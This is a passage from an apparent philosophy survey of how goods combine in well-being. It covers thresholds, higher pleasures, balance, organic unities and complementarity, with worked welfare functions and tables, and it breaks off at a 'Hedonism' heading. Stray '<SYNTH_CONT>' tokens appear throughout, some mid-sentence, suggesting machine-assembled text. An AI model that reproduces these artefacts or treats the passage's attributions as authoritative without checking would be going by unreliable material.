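Nussbaum's thresholds are minimums that each person is entitled to reach, whereas the threshold in the table is the point above which more of a good adds no value. Suppose health and education each have a required minimum of 2 units and a satiation point of 4. A person with 1 unit of health and 50 of education scores 5 (1 + 4) on the satiation curve, while a person with 2 units of each scores only 4. Yet by Nussbaum's test, only the first person lacks something she is entitled to.

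Nussbaum describes what governments owe their citizens and does not offer a complete account of how well a life goes. She also asks for opportunities rather than results, so a person who fasts by choice still has the capability to be well nourished. A welfare function based on her test would be closer to a minimum than to a sum, because reaching the threshold for health satisfies the test only if the person has already reached the other thresholds.

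The test doesn't rank lives above the thresholds. Suppose a person has 10 units of effort to divide between two goods and must give each at least 2. The divisions (2, 8) and (5, 5) both pass. If value above the minimum is the linear function x + 1.1y, she should choose (2, 8), which puts as much into the second good as the thresholds allow. If it is √x + 1.1√y, the best division is about (4.5, 5.5). A required minimum of each good is therefore compatible with putting all the remaining effort into one of them.

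The test also does not rank lives that fail it. A person with only 3 units of effort cannot reach both minimums, and the test does not show whether (2, 1) or (0, 3) is better for her, since both fall short. Nussbaum regards such choices as tragic, because every option denies the person something she is owed, and thinks governments should work towards a situation where nobody faces them.

### Higher and lower goods

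John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. He counted a pleasure as higher if people who know both kinds would not give it up for any quantity of the other. James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), distinguished two versions of this idea. In the stronger version, even the smallest amount of the higher good outranks any amount of the lower. In the weaker version, which Griffin called discontinuity, enough of the higher good outranks any amount of the lower.

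Roger Crisp tests such views with a case in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997). A soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and that of an oyster. Haydn will live to 77 and have success, friends and much enjoyment. The oyster will have only the mildest bodily pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can last as long as the soul likes.

Most people would choose Haydn's life over the oyster's. Suppose Haydn's life is worth 100 units a year, or 7,700 over his 77 years, and the oyster gets 0.01 units of pleasure a year. If pleasure adds up, the oyster's life matches the value of Haydn's after 770,000 years. If the value of the oyster's total pleasure is the square root of the amount, this takes about 5.9 billion years. If that value has a ceiling below 7,700, the oyster's life never matches Haydn's.

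A ceiling on the oyster's kind of pleasure therefore supports the weaker version of Mill's idea without a separate rule about quality. But the ceiling has to apply to the whole life, because if it applied to each year separately, a long enough oyster life would still be the better one.

On either version, the pleasures between Haydn's and the oyster's pose a problem. A long series of pleasures could run from Haydn's to the oyster's, each only slightly less fine than the one before. If enough of the first outranks any amount of the last, and the ranking is consistent, then at some step enough of one pleasure must outrank any amount of the next. Pummer mentions this kind of difficulty for hedonists who accept such superiorities, since a very slight difference between two pleasures would make a difference in value that no extra time could make up.

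The lexical view also leads back to a corner solution, in which all effort goes to one good. Suppose a person divides 10 units of effort between philosophy, as a higher good, and bodily comfort, as a lower one. On the strong version, comfort matters only for choosing between options that give her equal amounts of philosophy. She should therefore put all 10 units into philosophy, even if each unit of effort could produce either one unit of philosophy or a thousand units of comfort.

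The weaker version can have nearly the same result. Let W = h + 2l/(l + 1), where h is the amount of the higher good and l the amount of the lower. More than 2 units of the higher good then outrank any amount of the lower. If a unit of either good takes one unit of effort and she has 10 units of effort, her best division is about 9.6 units of the higher good and 0.4 of the lower. With 100 units of effort, she would still put only about 0.4 into the lower good and the rest into the higher.

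Mill described a happy life as one with many and various pleasures. Someone who accepts the strong version can agree, but has to explain why such a life includes lower pleasures by pointing to their effects, much as additivists explain the mixed life. A philosopher, for example, needs to eat and rest to keep doing philosophy.

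## Balance as a good in itself

Some people think that a life should not concentrate too much on one good, even if its total amount of good is high. Hurka (1987), in *The Well-Rounded Life*, argues that a balance of different goods can have special value, for ordinary people as well as for figures like Leonardo da Vinci. Hammerton, in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, quotes him as saying that even modest achievements, in the right proportions, can give a life "an intrinsically desirable shape".

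Hurka (1993) returned to the idea in a chapter of *Perfectionism* with the same title. He calls these goods "perfections", and holds that the value of one more unit of one perfection, relative to another, depends on how much of each the person has already achieved. If she has achieved much more knowledge than physical skill, for example, further skill matters relatively more. He applies the same idea within a single perfection, so that it is better to achieve several kinds of knowledge than only one.

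Kauppinen (2009) points out in *Working Hard and Kicking Back* that Hurka denied that his perfectionism was an account of well-being. But Hurka later discussed balance as a matter of what is good for a person. Kraut reports that Hurka's *The Best Things in Life*, a book about what is best for the individual, ends with a chapter on whether it is better to specialise or to be well-rounded.

### Indifference graphs

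Hurka presents his view with indifference graphs, which economists use to show how people trade one thing for another. Each axis measures the amount of one good, so every point represents a possible life. Each curve joins lives that are equally good.

For example, the lives (2, 8), (4, 4) and (8, 2) all score 16 on the function W = xy, so they lie on the same curve. A person at (2, 8) could give up 4 units of y to gain 2 units of x and be no worse off. Once she has 4 units of each, she would need 4 more units of x to make up for losing 2 of y. The curve is steep where she has little x, flattens as she gets more, and bulges towards the point where both amounts are zero.

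Balancing produces curves that bulge like the one above. If a unit of x is instead always worth the same amount of y, the curves are straight lines. If any gain in x outranks every gain in y, there are no curves, because no two different lives are equally good.

The frontier marks the limit of what the person can achieve. If she has 10 units of effort to divide, the frontier is the line x + y = 10. It crosses the curve for 16 at (2, 8) and (8, 2), and every point on the line between them lies on a higher curve. The highest curve it reaches is the one for 25, which it touches at (5, 5), so that point is her best life.

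Indifference curves show how much of one good makes up for a loss of another, but not why. The functions xy and log x + log y rank lives in the same way, so they have the same indifference curves, which bulge toward the origin. In the second function, each good contributes separately, with diminishing returns. Curves of this shape therefore do not show that evenness is good in itself.

In Hurka's example, someone who has had much more pleasure than knowledge would benefit more from a little extra knowledge than from a large increase in pleasure. On the function √x + √y, a person with 100 units of pleasure and 1 of knowledge gains as much from a second unit of knowledge as from about 8.5 more units of pleasure. Hurka concedes that a life with an immense amount of pleasure and no knowledge could still, in theory, be ideal. The sum of square roots allows this, but the product does not, because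 it gives any life without knowledge a score of zero. His balancing view therefore need not be as demanding as the product.

### Dilettantes and specialists

Even if balance is good, trying to achieve it may not be the best use of a person's time. Hurka points out that people who spread their effort widely may achieve little in anything, which he calls the dilettante's disadvantage. But he also discusses the costs of concentration, the losses from specialising too much, since a person can sometimes get more good in total by spreading her effort.

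The earlier example of the violin and mathematics, with the feasible set √x + √y ≤ √10, illustrates the dilettante's disadvantage. This set arises if a person has ten hours to divide and h hours of work produce h²/10 units of a good. With equal weights, the sum x + y is highest if she specialises completely. The sum of the square roots is about 3.16 everywhere on the frontier, so every division of her time is equally good. The product is highest at 2.5 units of each good, although her total is then only half a specialist's.

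To include the drawbacks of concentrating on one pursuit, suppose she gets tired and her last hours of work are less productive. Two hours on a pursuit produce 0.5 units, five produce 2, eight produce 6 and ten produce 7. The table compares three ways of dividing ten hours between two pursuits.

| Hours | Amounts (x, y) | x + y | √x + √y | xy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 7, 0 | 7 | 2.65 | 0 |
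| 8 and 2 | 6, 0.5 | 6.5 | 3.16 | 3 |
| 5 and 5 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 |

Hurka concludes that most people do best with moderate specialisation in one or a few goods. Here, that is true only with the square roots. Complete specialisation is best with the sum, and an even split is best with the product. His conclusion therefore depends on how strongly the curves bulge as well as on the two facts about effort.

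### Can more of a good make a life worse?

Hammerton takes Hurka to mean that well-being depends on both the quantity of goods in a life and their balance, so a balanced life can be better than a lopsided one that contains more good in total. His example compares a life with 5 units of each of two goods to one with 3 units of one good and 8 of the other. He contrasts this with a more controversial comparison, between (5, 5) and (5, 10), where the lopsided life has as much of one good and more of the other.

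The table gives the scores of these lives on five functions. The last two use the penalty formula W = x + y − k|x − y|, with k = ½ and k = 2.

| Welfare function | (5, 5) | (3, 8) | (5, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| √x + √y | 4.47 | 4.56 | 5.40 |
| xy | 25 | 24 | 50 |
| Sum minus half the gap | 10 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| Sum minus twice the gap | 10 | 1 | 5 |

Diminishing returns do not always make the more even life better. With the square roots, (3, 8) is slightly better than (5, 5), and with the logarithm log₂(1 + x) from the previous section, the two lives are equal. The product is higher for (5, 5), but only by 25 to 24. With the penalty formula, (5, 5) is better whenever k is greater than 0.2.

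Preferring (5, 5) to (5, 10) requires a much larger penalty. Each unit added to the larger amount raises the total by 1 and widens the gap by 1, so it makes the life worse only if k is greater than 1. Hammerton takes no position on whether such a preference can be justified.

A penalty for imbalance this large is hard to defend in the case of friendship and knowledge. With k = 2, a person with 5 units of friendship and 10 of knowledge could double her well-being by forgetting half of what she knows, even if she gained no friendship. It may seem more plausible that extra pleasure might spoil a life that already has too much of it, but we tend to imagine such a person neglecting her work or her friends, in which case the extra pleasure has reduced her other goods. Hurka's claim about relative value doesn't require so large a penalty, since it implies only that more of a good adds relatively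 little when a person already has plenty of it.

Hammerton also suggests that a small increase in imbalance matters little in a balanced life and more in a lopsided one. One simple formula for this subtracts a tenth of the square of the gap between x and y from their sum. Starting from (5, 5), the sixth unit of y then adds 0.9 to the life's value and the tenth adds 0.1, but the eleventh lowers it by 0.1. A smaller fraction of the square only delays the point at which more of a good makes the life worse. Avoiding this result requires a penalty that never grows by more than one unit for each unit added to the gap.

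### Darwin and the meaning of life

Charles Darwin's life was lopsided. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall wrote in 1907 that Darwin's scientific work had destroyed his imagination and sensibility. Darwin's health allowed him at most three hours of work a day, and Rashdall asked who would want him to have spent one of them on politics or philanthropy. Rashdall thought it would have been absurd to give up the discovery of the origin of species so that Darwin could go on enjoying Wordsworth. But Darwin reportedly told one of his daughters that if he could live again, he would read a few lines of poetry every day, and that he wished he had not let his mind "go to rot so".

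Hammerton thinks that both men were right, because Rashdall's verdict fits the meaning of Darwin's life and Darwin's own verdict fits his well-being. Theories of meaning and theories of well-being tend to name the same goods, such as love, knowledge and achievement. Hammerton argues that these goods combine differently in each, so the overlap doesn't show that "meaning" is just another word for well-being or part of it. In his view, meaning depends only on the quantity of the goods, while well-being also depends on their balance. If well-being is the sum of two goods minus half the gap between them, for example, (3, 8) is the more meaningful life, by 11 to 10, but (5, 5) is better for the person who lives it, by 10 to 8.5.

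He points out that many lives people regard as exceptionally meaningful, such as those of Marie Curie, Gandhi and Picasso, were lopsided. Leonardo's life was much more varied than Einstein's, but this does not seem to make it more meaningful. The proposal also explains why dying for a noble cause seems to add more to the meaning of a life than to its well-being. Such a death may bring a large amount of one or two goods, whereas the years it cuts off would have brought a greater variety of them.

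The Darwin case is weaker evidence for balance than it first seems. Rashdall was asking partly about the interests of the world, and the benefit of Darwin's discoveries to other people is not part of Darwin's own well-being. Darwin's regret is also easy to explain without treating balance as a good in itself. If he had 10 units of science and no poetry, exchanging 0.1 units of science for 0.1 units of poetry would add about 20 times as much well-being as it removed under the square-root function, which gives no extra value to evenness. Hammerton himself argues that Rashdall exaggerated how much science Darwin would have lost by living a broader life, since Darwin discovered natural selection early and spent years working out his ideas before publishing them. But the less science Darwin would have lost, the less his case shows about giving up a large amount of one good for the sake of balance.

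### Balance over time

A life can also be balanced across its stages, so that what is best for a person now depends on what she has already done. Kauppinen defends this idea in reply to an example by the philosopher Dan Haybron. Angela, a distinguished British diplomat aged 62, is about to retire with her husband to a villa in Tuscany when a political crisis breaks out abroad. Her government asks her to take a demanding post, and she accepts. She works for six more years, retires, and dies of a stroke five years later.

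Haybron describes Angela, a diplomat who takes a post at 62 instead of retiring. He thinks she would have been better off retiring, although the post made fuller use of her abilities, and he uses the case against the view that well-being consists in exercising human capacities well. Kauppinen replies that Haybron considers only the rest of Angela's life. She has already spent decades on diplomacy, with little time for her family or for reading, so retirement would add what her life has lacked. By contrast, Kauppinen thinks that a woman who has taken it easy all her life and gets her first serious chance at diplomacy at 62 should take the job.

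Kauppinen offers two versions of the view. Star Turn is the view that each important capacity should play a leading role at some point in a life, but the person can choose when. Animal Nature is the view that the best time for each capacity depends on the person's stage of life, so leisure and family suit Angela's age. This version allows exceptions, such as for someone who missed an earlier chance. Kauppinen doesn't choose between them.

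To show that quantity and balance can be combined, he gives Angela scores from 0 to 100 for three capacities. If she keeps working, her scores are 80, 50 and 20, and if she retires they are 60, 50 and 37. He weights the capacities by 1.5, 1 and 0.8, which gives totals of 186 for working and 169.6 for retiring. He then subtracts the distance of each score from the average of the three. For working, the average is 50 and the distances add up to 60, which leaves 126. For retiring, the average is 49 and the distances add up to 24, which leaves 145.6. (Kauppinen gives 25 and 144.6, a small slip that does not affect the result.)

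With two equally weighted goods, this formula is the same as the penalty formula with k = 1, so adding to the larger amount gains nothing. With three capacities, more of one can make a life worse. If a person scores 20, 50 and 80, in the same order, raising the last score from 80 to 81 adds 0.8 to her weighted total but 1.33 to the penalty.

The formula also gives specialists low totals. Kauppinen wants it to allow that someone like Einstein may be better off focusing on physics, because he can become exceptional at it. Yet a life with scores of 100, 20 and 20 totals only 79.3, about the same as a life with 24 in each capacity. Kauppinen mentions a milder version that subtracts only how far scores fall below the average. On that version, retirement still scores higher, by 157.6 to 156, and a life with about 40 in each capacity matches Einstein's.

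Angela's case also has a simpler explanation. After a hectic career, she would probably enjoy Tuscany more than a woman who had been relaxing for decades. Her past could then give her a reason to retire even if balance had no value in itself. A better test would be whether retirement would still benefit Angela more if both women enjoyed it equally.

### Mediocrity and other explanations

A common worry about balance is that it encourages people to do many things badly. Hurka replies that well-roundedness is an ideal in principle, but that the best lives people can achieve usually involve moderate specialisation. This answers the worry if the value of balance is modest. In the ten-hour example, a person who maximises the sum of the square roots spends eight hours on her main pursuit. But a person who maximises the product chooses 2 units of each good over 6 of one and 0.5 of the other, which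 a critic could fairly call mediocre.

The view can also rank a genius's unbalanced life above a balanced one if the penalty for imbalance is small enough. With k = ½, someone who can reach 30 units of physics but nothing else scores 15, compared with 10 for a life with 5 units of each good. We may also admire great specialists partly for what they did for others, and we can do so while thinking that a broader life would have been better for them.

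It is also unclear whether people who prefer the balanced life are responding to its balance. Hammerton discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit, who as a student played jazz trumpet, wrote poetry and edited a magazine, but later devoted himself almost entirely to philosophy. He and his partner took only two vacations in 35 years. Hammerton thinks that many people would find such a life repulsive even if it allowed them to achieve much more. They may assume that it contains less pleasure. Hammerton replies that Parfit clearly enjoyed philosophy, and that his life still seems unattractive even if we suppose it was as pleasant as a more varied one.

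However, two lives with equal pleasure can still differ in other ways. Parfit's sister said that spending time with family was not a priority for him, so we may be responding to a loss of close relationships. Hammerton's *The Good Life Paradox* gives a cleaner comparison. One life has 100 units of good, all from intellectual achievement, while a balanced life has 98 units spread across knowledge, relationships, beauty and moral development. Hammerton expects us to think the balanced life is better for the person.

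What this example shows depends on what its units measure. If they measure amounts of each good, diminishing returns are enough to explain the preference for balance. For instance, if the value of each good is the square root of its amount, 100 units of one good are worth 10, while 24.5 units of each of four goods are worth 19.8 in total. If the units are already adjusted for diminishing returns, the example tests whether balance adds value of its own. But it is much harder to judge, because we have to imagine that the hundredth unit of intellectual achievement does as much for the person as her first unit of friendship.

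Comparing two people with the same amount of friendship would separate these explanations better. Suppose each has 5 units of friendship, but one has 2 units of knowledge and the other has 8. If friendship and knowledge have separate diminishing returns, another unit of friendship is worth the same to both people. If balance is good in itself and k = ½, that unit adds 0.5 to the first life and 1.5 to the second, where friendship is the scarcer good. Someone who doesn't care about balance could also agree that the unit adds more to the second life, because she thinks knowledge makes friendship more valuable.

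## The view that goods complete one another

Some philosophers regard certain goods as complements, meaning that one can make another more valuable to a person, as knowledge might do for friendship or pleasure for knowledge. Several of these philosophers hold that the best things in a life are combinations, such as the enjoyment of worthwhile work.

An early argument of this kind appears in Plato's *Philebus*. Socrates asks Protarchus, who is defending pleasure, whether he would accept a life full of the greatest pleasures but without thought, memory or true belief. Protarchus says at first that he would need nothing else. Socrates replies that he could not then remember past pleasures, look forward to future ones, or even believe that he was enjoying himself, and compares this to the life of a mollusc. Protarchus gives in. He also rejects a life of complete knowledge with no pleasure or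 pain, and prefers a mixture to either. Socrates concludes that neither pleasure nor thought is the good, because a person who had the good would need nothing more.

The argument counts against the view that only one thing is good for a person, but it doesn't show that pleasure and thought raise each other's value. If the pleasure in the first life is worth 12 and the thought in the second is worth 10, a life that contains both is worth 22 by simple addition. Part of the loss Socrates describes is also a loss of pleasure, since people enjoy remembering and looking forward.

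Later in the dialogue, Socrates lets every kind of knowledge into the mixture but keeps out the most intense pleasures, because they disturb thought. He adds that a mixture without measure and proportion ruins both its ingredients and itself. If he is right, the value of a life depends on how its parts fit together as well as on what they are.

### Organic unities

G. E. Moore gave this idea a general form in *Principia Ethica* (1903). According to his principle of organic unities, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have on their own. His best-known example is the awareness of beauty. He thought that awareness by itself and a beautiful object that nobody perceives each have little value, but that being aware of a beautiful object is very good.

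In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998), Hurka distinguishes two ways to understand the principle. Suppose reading a poem without enjoying it is worth 1, enjoyment alone is worth 1, and enjoying the poem is worth 10. On Moore's understanding, each part is still worth 1, and the combination adds 8. On the other, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends, the parts change in value when they are combined. Reading the poem might then be worth 6 and the enjoyment 4, and the combination would add nothing.

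Hurka argues that the two views can always produce the same totals but explain them differently. Suppose a criminal deserves to suffer, and his suffering makes the situation better. If the parts keep their value, his pain is still bad, so we should regret it even if we approve of the punishment. If the parts change their value, there may be nothing to regret. The difference matters less to someone deciding how to live, because either way a poem is worth more to a reader who enjoys it.

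### Enjoying what is good

Derek Parfit applied the idea to theories of well-being in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He suggested that hedonists and objective-list theorists might each have seen only half the truth. Knowledge, rational activity, love and the awareness of beauty might have little or no value for a person who takes no pleasure in them, and pleasure in many other things might have none either. Her good might consist in having these goods while strongly wanting them.

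Robert Adams holds a similar view, that what is good for a person is "a life characterized by enjoyment of the excellent" (quoted in Sarch's *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, 2009). He explains excellence as resemblance to God. Kagan, in *Well-Being as Enjoying the Good* (2009), equates well-being with the enjoyment of objective goods. He allows that knowledge without enjoyment can make a person's life better, but denies that it makes the person any better off. Adams and Kagan both accept the disputed claim that a life without pleasure cannot be good for the person who lives it. Susan Wolf has a related theory of meaning, which she considers one element of a good life among others. She thinks meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", so neither a pointless hobby that someone loves nor a worthy job that bores them is meaningful.

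These views differ in how much value they give the parts on their own. Hurka calls a theory radical if it gives pleasure and objective goods no value by themselves, and moderate if it gives each some value and the combination more. A theory can also treat pleasure and objective goods differently. On one reading of Mill, for example, any pleasure has some value and reading poetry without pleasure has none, but the pleasure of reading poetry is better than other pleasures. Woodard (2019), in *Hybrid Theories of Well-Being*, likewise separates views on which one component is necessary for another to have value from views on which it amplifies that value.

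### Three rules

Let p be the amount of pleasure in a life and g the amount of objective goods such as knowledge. The table compares a plain sum with three rules that make p and g complements. The first two lives in the table resemble those in the *Philebus*. The mixed life has a smaller total than either of them, so the plain sum cannot explain a preference for it.

| Rule | Life of pleasure (12, 0) | Life of thought (0, 10) | Mixed life (4, 4) |
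|---|---|---|---|
| p + g | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| min(p, g) | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| p × g | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| p + g + ½pg | 12 | 10 | 16 |

The minimum and the product fit a radical theory, on which neither good has any value without the other. The last rule fits a moderate theory. Its general form is p + g + kpg, where k measures how much the combination adds. The mixed life scores highest here whenever k is greater than ¼. With k = 10, it scores 168 while the life of pleasure still scores 12, which is close to Parfit's suggestion that the parts have little value alone. To represent the reading of Mill on which poetry needs pleasure to have any value, we can drop the separate g, leaving p + kpg. With k = ½, the life of thought then scores 0 and the other two lives each score 12.

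Even a small k can make a mixed life best. Suppose a person has 10 units of effort to divide between p and g, and her welfare is p + 1.1g + kpg. If k is zero, she should put everything into g. With all 10 units in g, the first bit of p adds welfare at a rate of 1 + 10k, while more g adds it at a rate of 1.1, so she should pursue some of each if k is greater than 0.01. With k = 0.1, her best split is 4.5 units of p and 5.5 of g.

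The product has two serious faults. First, because a missing good makes the score zero, a life with 12 million units of pleasure and no knowledge scores no higher than a life spent in a coma. Second, the product gives the wrong results when amounts can be negative. Suppose p is pleasure minus pain, and g falls below zero when failures and delusions outweigh successes and knowledge. A miserable, deluded person with −4 units of each then scores 16, the same as the person with the mixed life. If only her pleasure is negative, at −4, each unit of knowledge she gains lowers her score by 4.

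Adding p and g separately fixes the first fault but not the second. With k = ½, a person with −6 units of each good scores −12 + 18 = 6, which is higher than the score of a person with none of either. Counting the extra term only when both amounts are positive fixes this, and it creates no sudden jump because the term shrinks to zero as either amount does. Scoring a life by the smaller of the two amounts never turns two negatives into a positive, but it gives a life with 100 units of pleasure and −1 of knowledge a score of −1.

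Like the product, the moderate rule can rank lives in the same order as a sum of logarithms. With k = 1, p + g + pg equals (1 + p)(1 + g) − 1, which ranks lives in the same order as log₂(1 + p) + log₂(1 + g). The moderate rule and this sum differ only in the sizes they assign to gains. Under the moderate rule, another unit of knowledge adds more to a happy person's life than to the life of an unhappy person with the same amount of knowledge, while under the sum it adds the same to both.

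### Sarch's thresholds and exponents

Sarch treats happiness and success in worthwhile projects as the components of a good life, and he looks for a way to combine them other than a plain sum or a plain product. He rejects the product because he thinks a life with some happiness and no success, or the reverse, still has positive value.

Sarch objects to adding happiness and success together by comparing Jerry and Kerry. Jerry gets immense pleasure from a worthless magazine and achieves almost nothing. Kerry has a quarter as much pleasure and an equal measure of success. If Jerry has 100 units of happiness and no success, his total is 100, while Kerry's is 50, with 25 from each. Sarch thinks Kerry's success might well make up for the difference in pleasure, and that no amount of pleasure like Jerry's could completely make up for accomplishing nothing.

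In one of Sarch's proposals, a person must reach a threshold for both happiness and success to have what he calls a minimally good life. If she has too little of one, more of the other always helps her, but never enough to reach that level. Suppose both thresholds are 25, so that a minimally good life scores 50, which Kerry just reaches and Jerry never can. Sarch admits the drawback that a person's score can jump suddenly at a threshold. A person with 100 units of happiness and 24.9 of success scores less than 50, but with 25.1 units of success she scores about 125.

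His preferred rule has no such jump. The value of a person's happiness is its amount raised to a power that depends on her success, and the value of her success depends in the same way on her happiness. The power is 1 at the threshold. For positive amounts, it falls towards 0 below the threshold and rises towards a limit, perhaps 2, above it. If Jerry's lack of success lowers the power applied to his happiness to ½, his 100 units of happiness contribute only 10, while Kerry, who is at both thresholds, still scores 50.

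For negative amounts, the powers work in the opposite direction, so low success makes unhappiness worse. If the power is 1.5, a person with −4 units of each scores −8 − 8 = −16, compared with −8 under the sum and +16 under the product. However, the rule gives odd results for very small amounts. Sarch notes that when success is high enough to raise the power to 1.8, 0.2 units of happiness contribute only 0.055, although high success is supposed to increase their value.

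A larger problem is that the discount on Jerry's happiness puts no limit on its total value. The square root of 2,500 is 50, so Jerry matches Kerry with 2,500 units of happiness and overtakes her with more. Sarch's own objection to the sum therefore also applies to the preferred rule. The thresholds do limit the total, but they produce the jump.

Sarch's later paper, *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure*, presents theories with several components as an alternative to the more common "adjustment strategy", which takes one basic good, such as pleasure, and adjusts its value according to the worth of its object. The difference matters for joyless success because, if pleasure is the only basic good, a life without pleasure has no value to adjust.

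### Which pleasure goes with which good?

Every rule so far uses only the total amounts of the components. Sarch gives an example of what this leaves out. Jack loves reading a worthless magazine and succeeds in worthwhile projects that give him no pleasure. Jill has the same amount of pleasure and the same amount of success, but her pleasure comes from her projects. The sum, the product and the minimum all give them equal scores. Anyone who thinks the best thing is to enjoy what is good will say Jill is better off.

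To represent that judgement, we have to combine pleasure and worth within each activity and then add up the results. Suppose Jack gets 10 units of pleasure from a magazine with no worth, and none from projects worth 10. If we multiply pleasure by worth, the magazine gives 10 × 0 and the projects give 0 × 10, so his total is zero. Jill gets 10 units of pleasure from projects worth 10, so her total is 10 × 10, or 100. Diminishing returns to total pleasure and total worth cannot explain this difference, because both lives contain 10 units of each.

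Sarch thinks that Jack and Jill are about equally well off, with Jill perhaps slightly ahead. He could give extra weight to pleasure in worthwhile things, but decides that the small difference does not justify a more complicated theory.

Hurka argues that the composite view requires the pleasure to be taken in the objective good itself. Someone who reads poetry without interest while enjoying a piece of chocolate has pleasure and an objective good at the same time, but she does not enjoy reading the poetry. She would also have to enjoy it for its own sake, not because it will impress someone. Kagan adds that the good should cause the pleasure.

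Pummer considers a similar requirement, that each good must overlap with enough pleasure, and objects that it can make tiny differences in pleasure matter enormously.

### Hooker's case against required combinations

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker argues that each good can benefit a person without the others. He defends this view mainly against Joseph Raz, who holds that well-being consists in the whole-hearted and successful pursuit of worthwhile goals.

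Hooker asks us to imagine Ajay, who has some success in worthwhile pursuits and then discovers a drink he can savour every night before bed, or begins to have especially pleasant dreams. Hooker thinks this makes Ajay better off, if only a little. Raz had anticipated this objection, writing that enjoying the warmth of the sun or the sight of a rose does not improve his own life. He allowed that it might improve the life of a flower lover, whose activities it fits. Hooker agrees that the rose means more to the flower lover, but thinks the pleasure still does everyone else a little good.

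Hooker also argues that a good can benefit someone who rejects it. In his example, a woman is in a relationship she did not choose, and resents it for years. Eventually she sees that it was a blessing, perhaps the only significant good in her life. Hooker thinks she would be right to conclude that she had been better off all along than she realised. The relationship would have benefited her even if she had never discovered this, because her discovery did not create the benefit. Her resentment was a loss to be weighed against that benefit.

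Raz's view is vulnerable to both cases, as is any theory on which unmatched pleasures and unappreciated goods have no value. The product of total amounts, p × g, gives the right result for Ajay. He already has some worthwhile success, so an extra unit of pleasure raises the product even if it comes from a drink. The product gives the wrong result only if Ajay has no success at all, and Hooker says that the amount of success makes no difference to his argument.

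Neither case counts against the moderate view. On the rule p + g + ½pg, the drink helps Ajay and the relationship helps the woman who resents it, but each would help more if combined with other goods. Hooker comes close to accepting this when he says that the greatest well-being consists in the combination that Raz describes. An additivist can also explain Hooker's claim, because a life with both goods contains more good than a life with only one.

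### Does the whole add anything?

Hurka's doubts apply even to moderate theories. He argues that defenders of organic unities have compared the whole with the wrong parts.

Hurka begins with the objective part. Suppose Picasso painted, or Tiger Woods played golf, only for the money, and would have counted blades of grass if that had paid better. Suppose also that his life was full of other pleasures, so that we are not simply reacting to a lack of joy. Hurka thinks such a life would still be considerably better than one in which he earned the same money counting grass. An excellent activity can therefore have substantial value even for someone who does not care about it for its own sake.

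The other part is an attitude that suits its object. Aristotle's beliefs about motion were largely false, but he may have taken great pleasure in what he believed was knowledge. Hurka thinks this pleasure was good in a way that the pleasure of chocolate is not, because it was a fitting response to the knowledge Aristotle thought he had. Hurka regards such attitudes as a form of virtue, since they consist in loving what is good.

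Whether enjoyed knowledge is worth more than the sum of its parts depends on which kind of pleasure is counted as a part. Suppose that knowledge alone is worth 5 and enjoyed knowledge 9. If the pleasure is valued like that of chocolate, at 1, the combination seems to add 3. But the pleasure in enjoyed knowledge is Aristotle's kind, and if that is worth 4 even when the belief behind it is false, the combination adds nothing. Hurka does not claim to have shown that the extra value is always zero, only that it becomes very hard to tell whether there is any.

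Hurka supports his suspicion with cases that involve other people. If someone is pleased by a friend's happiness, both the happiness and the pleasure are good. If the friend is only pretending to be happy, the happiness is missing. Hurka doubts that we also need to count the mismatch between the pleasure and the facts as a further loss. He admits that a person's attitudes to her own life might work differently.

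The fitting attitude need not be pleasant. A person who is ashamed of her own malice is responding suitably to something bad. Hurka argues that if shame and malice together also form a whole with extra value, pleasure as such plays no part in creating that value. The attitude has to fit its object, and whether it fits does not depend on how she feels about it. He therefore thinks the most plausible hybrid theories combine two objective elements. The pleasantness of enjoying poetry can still be good, but as a separate item added to the total.

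Defenders of the composite view can challenge this account of the parts by questioning Hurka's assumption that a fitting attitude benefits the person who has it. Someone who agrees with Hooker that moral virtue is not an element of well-being might think that Aristotle's mistaken pleasure was admirable, but no better for him than an equally strong pleasure of another kind. In that case 5 + 1 again falls short of 9, and the remaining 3 still needs an explanation.

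A third person, Joan, helps separate the two views. Joan succeeds in one worthwhile project but takes no pleasure in it, and she takes pleasure in another that she wrongly believes has succeeded. She has as much success and as much fitting pleasure as Jill, but the two don't match. If the parts simply add up, Joan is as well off as Jill, but if the match has value, Jill is better off. Most people would probably choose Jill's life, but Joan also has a false belief about something important to her. If we suppose that Jill has an equally serious false belief about something else, the choice is much less obvious, which is some support for Hurka.

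Another reply is that some of the value of liking a thing does not depend on whether the liking is fitting. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *Hybrid Goods*, describe elements of well-being, such as friendship, whose value comes partly from attitudes that need no justification and partly from objective features. A person may be fonder of one friend than of another who is just as kind and interesting, and the first friendship may be better for her as a result. This would restore a subjective element to the theory, but it would not establish an organic unity, because the value of her fondness could be added to the value of the friendship.

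### Goods that sustain one another

Goods can also complete one another by helping to cause one another. The philosopher Michael Bishop builds a theory of well-being on this fact in *The Good Life* (2015). On his network theory, a person does well when her feelings, attitudes, traits and successes form a self-sustaining cycle, which he calls a positive causal network. For example, a confident person makes friends more easily, her friends cheer her up, her good mood helps her work, and success at work makes her more confident. He thinks a person's well-being depends on how strong her network is, and that fragments of a network also contribute to it.

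Suppose a person's good mood and her success at work each lose half their level every month, but each also gains half of the other's previous level. If she starts with 8 units of each, she stays at 8, whereas without the gains both would fall to 1 after three months. The links can also correct an imbalance, since someone who starts with 16 units of success and 0 of good mood has 8 of each a month later.

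An additivist can accept all of this, because the links make more combinations of goods attainable without changing what each unit is worth. Bishop makes the bolder claim that well-being consists in the network itself.

To test that claim, we need to compare two people who have the same goods from different causes. Both have the same moods, friendships and successes every month for 50 years. The first person's goods sustain one another, while the second person's come from unconnected strokes of luck that arrive exactly when needed. The first person has a stronger network, so Bishop's theory implies that her life is better, while an additivist has to call the two lives equal. The first life does seem better, but we would also expect it to be more secure, and its successes owe more to the person's own efforts. If we suppose that the second person's luck could never have run out, and that she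 worked just as hard for her successes, it is difficult to say what she is missing.

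## What each theory of well-being implies

A theory of well-being specifies what the components of a good life are. Sometimes it also settles how those components combine, but usually it leaves open several possibilities, such as addition, diminishing returns, balance and complementarity.

### Hedonism

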